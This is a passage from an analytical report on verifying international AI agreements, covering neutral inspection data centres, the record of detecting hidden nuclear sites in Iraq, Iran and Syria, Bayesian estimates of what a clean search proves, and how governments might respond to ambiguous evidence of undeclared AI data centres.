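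Harack considers the underlying technology, confidential computing, good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand attacks by the United States or China. For state secrets he suggests a neutral data centre that both sides would guard and inspect. The operator would bring in the data behind selected hashes, agreed tests would run there, and only the results would leave. The inspecting side also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass.

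The amount of data that leaves the site matters a great deal. Suppose that a corrupted device sent one 256-bit hash a second and could replace every bit with stolen weights. The largest Llama 3 model takes up 810 gigabytes, or about 6.5 trillion bits:

6.5 trillion bits ÷ 256 bits per second ≈ 800 years

At a thousand hashes a second, the theft would take about ten months. Slow connections therefore protect weights well, but they protect small secrets much less, since a password or the main idea behind a new training method could leak in seconds. To protect small secrets, the operator would have to rely on being able to check every hash before trusting the device.

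A neutral data centre for AI verification is still only a proposal, and nobody has shown that the complete chain, from the tap on the cable to the final test result, can resist a determined intelligence service. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and attempts to break the equipment. Two friendly governments could begin with one data centre and a low-value model, and ask their own intelligence agencies to try to steal it.

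## How much a search that finds nothing proves

An overseer could check chip records, satellite images and electricity bills, question staff, visit every suspicious building and still find no undeclared AI site. There may be none, or the search may have missed one. Nobody has yet run such a search, but governments and inspectors have been looking for secret nuclear plants for decades, and their record shows who tends to find them and how late.

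### Four hidden nuclear sites

| Site | Building began | Came to light | First source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | late 1980s | mid-1991 | a defector, then inspectors after a war |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | Iranian exiles |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or earlier | September 2009 | Western intelligence agencies |
| Reactor near Deir ez-Zor, Syria | 2001 | 2007, publicly in 2008 | Israeli intelligence |

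In about 1982, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which can then fuel reactors or, at high purity, bombs. IAEA inspectors visited the country's declared nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, while some of the secret work went on in neighbouring buildings. Western intelligence also missed most of the sites. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later identified more than twenty. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. A defector described the enrichment equipment, and in late June inspectors photographed lorries driving away with it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme in July.

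This failure led to the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997. States can choose whether to accept it, and neither Iran nor Syria was applying it when the other three sites in the table became known.

The exiles who revealed Natanz gave the right location but described the site as a plant for making reactor fuel. Four months later, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant. Iran argued that it had not yet needed to declare Natanz, because its agreement required a declaration only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under S.5054, the US Senate bill on data centres, the duty to report would also begin 180 days before a site opens.

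Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom, on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learnt that Western governments knew. The American, British and French leaders announced the discovery four days later. Israel obtained photographs from inside a reactor building in Syria in early 2007 and bombed the building that September. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, after it had cleared the site. They still found uranium particles, but the agency took until May 2011 to conclude that the building was very likely a reactor.

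None of the first leads in these cases came from routine inspections. This fits Baker's finding that the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspect sites. The public learnt of the sites about two to seven years after building began. But Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor had not started operating by then, so even a late discovery left governments time to respond.

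### The sites nobody found

The detection rate, meaning the share of hidden sites that are found, can't be calculated because nobody knows how many were built. The average delay among known cases probably underestimates how long detection takes, because it leaves out sites that haven't been found yet. For example, a site begun in 2022 that takes seven years to find won't enter the record until 2029.

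Some secrets come out only because their owner reveals them. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and told the world in 1993. Other governments had long suspected a weapons programme but had not confirmed the bombs.

There is some reason to think few nuclear programmes have succeeded in complete secrecy. A country that wants to deter its enemies usually tests a bomb or lets them know it has one, and earthquake sensors can detect a test. A developer that trains a model in secret and uses it only internally never has to do anything so conspicuous.

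Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the IAEA's with the Additional Protocol, have had no known major failures. Weaker systems before them repeatedly missed undeclared sites, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. That is encouraging, but the strongest systems have faced at most a few known attempts to cheat. Suppose that there were three and the inspectors caught them all. A system that catches only 37 per cent of cheats would still have a 5 per cent chance of doing that:

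0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05

So a perfect record over three attempts doesn't rule out a fairly poor system, even before allowing for attempts that nobody noticed.

An AI overseer could estimate the number of missed sites with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search separately and then compare their lists. If one team finds 80 sites, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

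80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

The teams have found 92 different sites, so about eight remain to be found. The method underestimates the total if both teams follow the same leads. If there are 100 sites but 58 appear on both lists, the estimate falls to 83. The teams would have found 82 and would conclude that they had missed one, when they had missed 18. The estimate is also too low if some sites, such as small ones, are hard for both teams to find.

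### Two false alarms

In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. Officials feared it would hold a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, in breach of a 1994 agreement. North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit, but admitted an American team in May 1999, around the time of a large shipment of food aid. The team found unfinished, empty tunnels that were the wrong shape for either purpose. A second visit a year later found no change.

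The visit showed what was in the tunnels, but it couldn't rule out secret nuclear work elsewhere in the country. North Korea was acquiring enrichment technology from Pakistan at about this time, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant in a building at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre. Satellites had photographed the building, but outsiders had not publicly identified its purpose.

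In Iraq the search was much larger. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UN inspectors made more than 700 inspections at 411 sites, looking for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA searched for nuclear work. On 7 March the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later. An American-led survey group with over a thousand staff then searched the country for more than a year and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

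Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted lying. American military intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports based on his account, and a reader could easily have mistaken them for many pieces of evidence that supported one another. An AI overseer who hears about a secret data hall from three agencies should first ask whether they all heard about it from the same person.

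### Iran since the strikes

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, the United States later joined in, and inspectors have never seen the plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. A declared site can therefore still be unmonitored, and inspectors may not know where it is.

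The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In June, a week after the signing of a memorandum on ending that war, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By mid-November Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

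The most serious gap concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but the agency has been unable to verify the stock since the bombing. The agency's last figure may still be correct, but it is nearly a year and a half old.

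Satellites can still show construction at sites that inspectors cannot enter. Iran has barred inspectors from Pickaxe Mountain, a heavily fortified site near Natanz that is up to 100 metres underground. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work there in 2026 than at any earlier time. According to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran's fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026), Grossi said that images showed movement but inspectors did not know what was happening inside. In late November President Trump said that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there. Both accounts could be true if work had paused, or if Trump meant nuclear work rather than construction.

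Analysts have also found a new site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, where visible work began in December 2025 (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). By 24 November 2026 it had at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. The research group that identified Natanz in 2002 said that a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out", while another analyst thought it could be a missile base. The analysts spotted the site within a year of the first visible work, much sooner than the public learnt of Fordow, but they don't yet know what it is for.

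### What a clean result is worth

How far a clean search should reassure an overseer depends on two numbers: the chance that a hidden site existed before the search, and the chance that the search would have found it. Suppose that the first is 10 per cent and the second is 80 per cent, and that the search never mistakes an innocent building for a hidden site. Out of 1,000 countries in this position, 100 would have a hidden site. The search would find 80 of these sites and miss 20, and it would also find nothing in the 900 countries without one:

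20 ÷ (20 + 900) ≈ 2.2 per cent

A search that finds nothing therefore lowers the estimated chance of a hidden site from 10 to about 2 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other starting estimates and for a weaker search.

| Chance before the search | After a clean search that finds 80% of sites | After a clean search that finds 50% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
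| 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 64% | 82% |

The bottom row helps to explain Iraq in 2003. The country had hidden a large weapons programme before, and many officials were nearly certain that it was hiding one again. Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure can reasonably still think the weapons exist after one search finds nothing. If a second, independent search with the same detection rate also finds nothing, their confidence should fall to 26 per cent, and after a third to 7 per cent. Officials who stayed as confident after hundreds of inspections were in effect assuming that inspectors had almost no chance of finding anything.

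The detection rate also depends on the size of the site. A search that would find 80 per cent of 300 MW sites might find only 10 per cent of 1 MW sites. If the chance of a hidden 1 MW site was 10 per cent beforehand, a search that finds nothing lowers it only to about 9 per cent. An overseer should therefore report the size of site that the search could have found and how likely it was to find one, and never simply that a country is clean.

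Small risks add up across countries. If 30 countries each have a 2.2 per cent chance of having a hidden site after a clean search, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one has a site is nearly 50 per cent. A clean result also goes out of date, because someone can start building the day after the search ends.

### When several methods fail together

As with the six layers of verification, combining search methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that an overseer uses chip records, electricity data and interviews, and that each would find a hidden site half the time. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

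1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5 per cent

If the chance of a hidden site is 10 per cent at the start and the three methods fail independently, a clean result from all three lowers it to 1.4 per cent. If the methods always fail together, perhaps because one government controls the chip importer, the electricity company and the staff, the second and third add nothing. The three together then catch only 50 per cent of hidden sites, and a clean result leaves a 5.3 per cent chance, almost four times as high.

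Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that one hidden site in five belongs to a government able to defeat all three methods. Each method independently finds 62.5 per cent of the other sites, so it still finds 50 per cent of all hidden sites. Together, the three methods find 76 per cent, and a search that finds nothing leaves a 2.6 per cent chance that a hidden site exists. More methods that the same government can defeat would never raise the detection rate above 80 per cent.

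Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", which is more plausible for a company acting alone than for a state. To get past the 80 per cent limit in the example, an overseer needs evidence from outside the suspected state, such as satellite images or testimony from an employee who has left the country.

### How AI sites differ from nuclear ones

| | Secret nuclear plant | Secret AI data centre | Which is easier to find |
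|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | radioactive particles that can last for years | none from the computing itself | nuclear plant |
| Building | a specialised facility, sometimes underground | looks like a warehouse or an ordinary data centre | nuclear plant |
| Time to build | usually several years | from a few months to two or three years | nuclear plant |
| Electricity | can be under 1 MW for a small centrifuge plant | tens or hundreds of megawatts for frontier training | AI data centre |
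| Key equipment | parts from many firms in many countries | chips from a few factories | AI data centre |

Radioactive traces have repeatedly helped inspectors after a tip. In 2003, inspectors suspected that Iran had tested centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) at a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed sampling for months and renovated the building, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Someone who removed the chips from a data hall would leave thick cables and cooling pipes, which could show an inspector that the hall had held computers but not what the computers had done.

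Faster construction is a bigger problem for the overseer. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to get the first 100,000 chips running at Colossus 1, in an existing factory building. That many H100s need another 23 days to reach California's frontier threshold, so such a project could be over in about five months. If the site had stayed hidden as long as Syria's reactor did, the developer would have had the finished model for more than five years before anyone found the building. Daley (2026) makes a similar point about training runs in *Proving the Negative*. If a run is discovered only after someone has copied the model, the discovery no longer serves as a warning.

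On the other hand, a large AI site uses far more power than a small centrifuge plant and depends on fewer suppliers. Watching suppliers has worked even in the nuclear trade, where they are more scattered. In October 2003, Western governments that had been watching a Pakistani-led smuggling network intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Monitoring the supply of frontier AI chips would be simpler, because only a few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that no one could build a secret factory for such chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex.

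Nuclear work also resembles AI in that an overseer has a much better chance of catching the first stage than the second. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), producing the material for a bomb creates detectable emissions or requires large, visible infrastructure, but the weapon itself can be built in small laboratories. Likewise, training a frontier model takes a large site, while running the finished model can take only a few servers.

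### Optimists and sceptics

The optimists have a strong case for the largest sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. The number of places to check is also manageable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. There must be more now, but the IAEA already monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying AI treaties need not be harder than some nuclear verification that states have already managed.

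Koopmanschap and Barten are more sceptical. They divide enforcement into controlling what monitored sites do, stopping new chips from reaching unmonitored ones, and finding capacity that is already hidden. They expect finding hidden capacity to become unworkable first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. A smaller site has fewer staff, leaves fewer records, and resembles many more ordinary buildings.

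Two trends support them. The computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together they reduce the power needed by a factor of 4.8. If both continue, a training run that needs a 100 MW site today would need:

- after one year: 100 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 21 MW
- after two years: 21 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 4.3 MW
- after three years: 4.3 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 0.9 MW

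Within three years, a search that reliably finds 100 MW sites would become nearly useless for enforcing a ban on a fixed level of capability, but it could still help enforce a rule that applies only to the most advanced AI.

The two sides disagree most about sites of roughly 10 to 50 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work suggesting that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW. FAS doubts that analysts can reliably detect them without a lead, and Epoch AI's reliance on announcements and news reports to find sites supports that view.

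Koopmanschap and Barten also see some reason for optimism. If states track every new chip from the factory, no new chips can reach hidden sites, and the search only has to account for chips that disappeared before the agreement began. That stock shrinks as chips break down, so good chip records would add more credibility to a search that finds nothing than sharper satellite images would.

Daley is sceptical for a political reason. He argues that science can narrow the range of acceptable uncertainty but cannot determine how much to accept within it. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification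 is hopeless. Meeting their demands would require more intrusive inspections, which would raise fears of spying and make states want to restrict access again.

He is right that no search can bring the risk to zero, but negotiators could use the calculations above to set a standard for verification, such as a 90 per cent chance of finding a 20 MW site within three months. They could then test the system by asking searchers to find ordinary sites whose locations a separate team knows. The results would probably be too favourable, because the owners of these sites are not trying to hide them, but a system that failed even this test would be inadequate.

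### Acting on an ambiguous finding

Most searches will produce some ambiguous evidence. Suppose a country has a 2.2 per cent chance of a hidden site after a clean search, and the overseer then learns of a 30 MW electricity load that nobody can explain. If such a load is ten times as likely to turn up in a country with a hidden site as in one without, the chance rises to about 18 per cent. That justifies a visit but is far too low to justify severe penalties. If the visit had a 95 per cent chance of revealing any hidden site but finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 1 per cent.

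Baker and colleagues list responses roughly from mildest to most severe. The overseer would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, so that asking need not look like an accusation. A factory owner may be able to explain the 30 MW load in an afternoon.

If the explanation is unconvincing, the overseer can investigate that company or building more intensively, with more interviews and larger random samples of chips. The IAEA does something similar when it orders a plant to repeat its whole inventory. Repeating the inventory is expensive, so operators have a reason to keep good records. The next step is to let inspectors see more than the rules normally allow, eventually perhaps even the code. That could resolve the doubt but would expose trade secrets, so it should require stronger evidence.

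In an extreme case, the overseer could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, idling 100,000 H100s would cost about $4.8 million a day. A pause can stop a suspected violation at a known data centre, but not at a hidden one, where the overseer can't check whether the chips are off. A pause therefore makes more sense when inspectors find unexplained computing at a declared site than when satellite images show an unexplained tunnel.

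Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to deter a state from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to punish. The overseer may sometimes punish an innocent state. A reversible penalty, such as a delay in approving new chip shipments, would therefore be fairer than a fine, and the overseer should lift it as soon as the evidence suggests the state is innocent.

A refusal to cooperate is harder to interpret. Associated Press reports that Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran may be hiding something, but a state that fears more air strikes also has a reason to keep the location of an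 undamaged plant secret. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a secret weapons programme than it would be in peacetime.

An AI treaty can avoid some of this guesswork by making refusal of inspection itself a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The overseer could then penalize keeping inspectors out without first proving what was in the building. In return, the treaty should protect sites that states open to inspection, for example by forbidding parties to attack them or to use inspectors' findings to choose targets.

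The parties should also agree on the consequences of a violation before anyone is suspected of one. In June 2011, after the IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely built a reactor, the agency's board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action.
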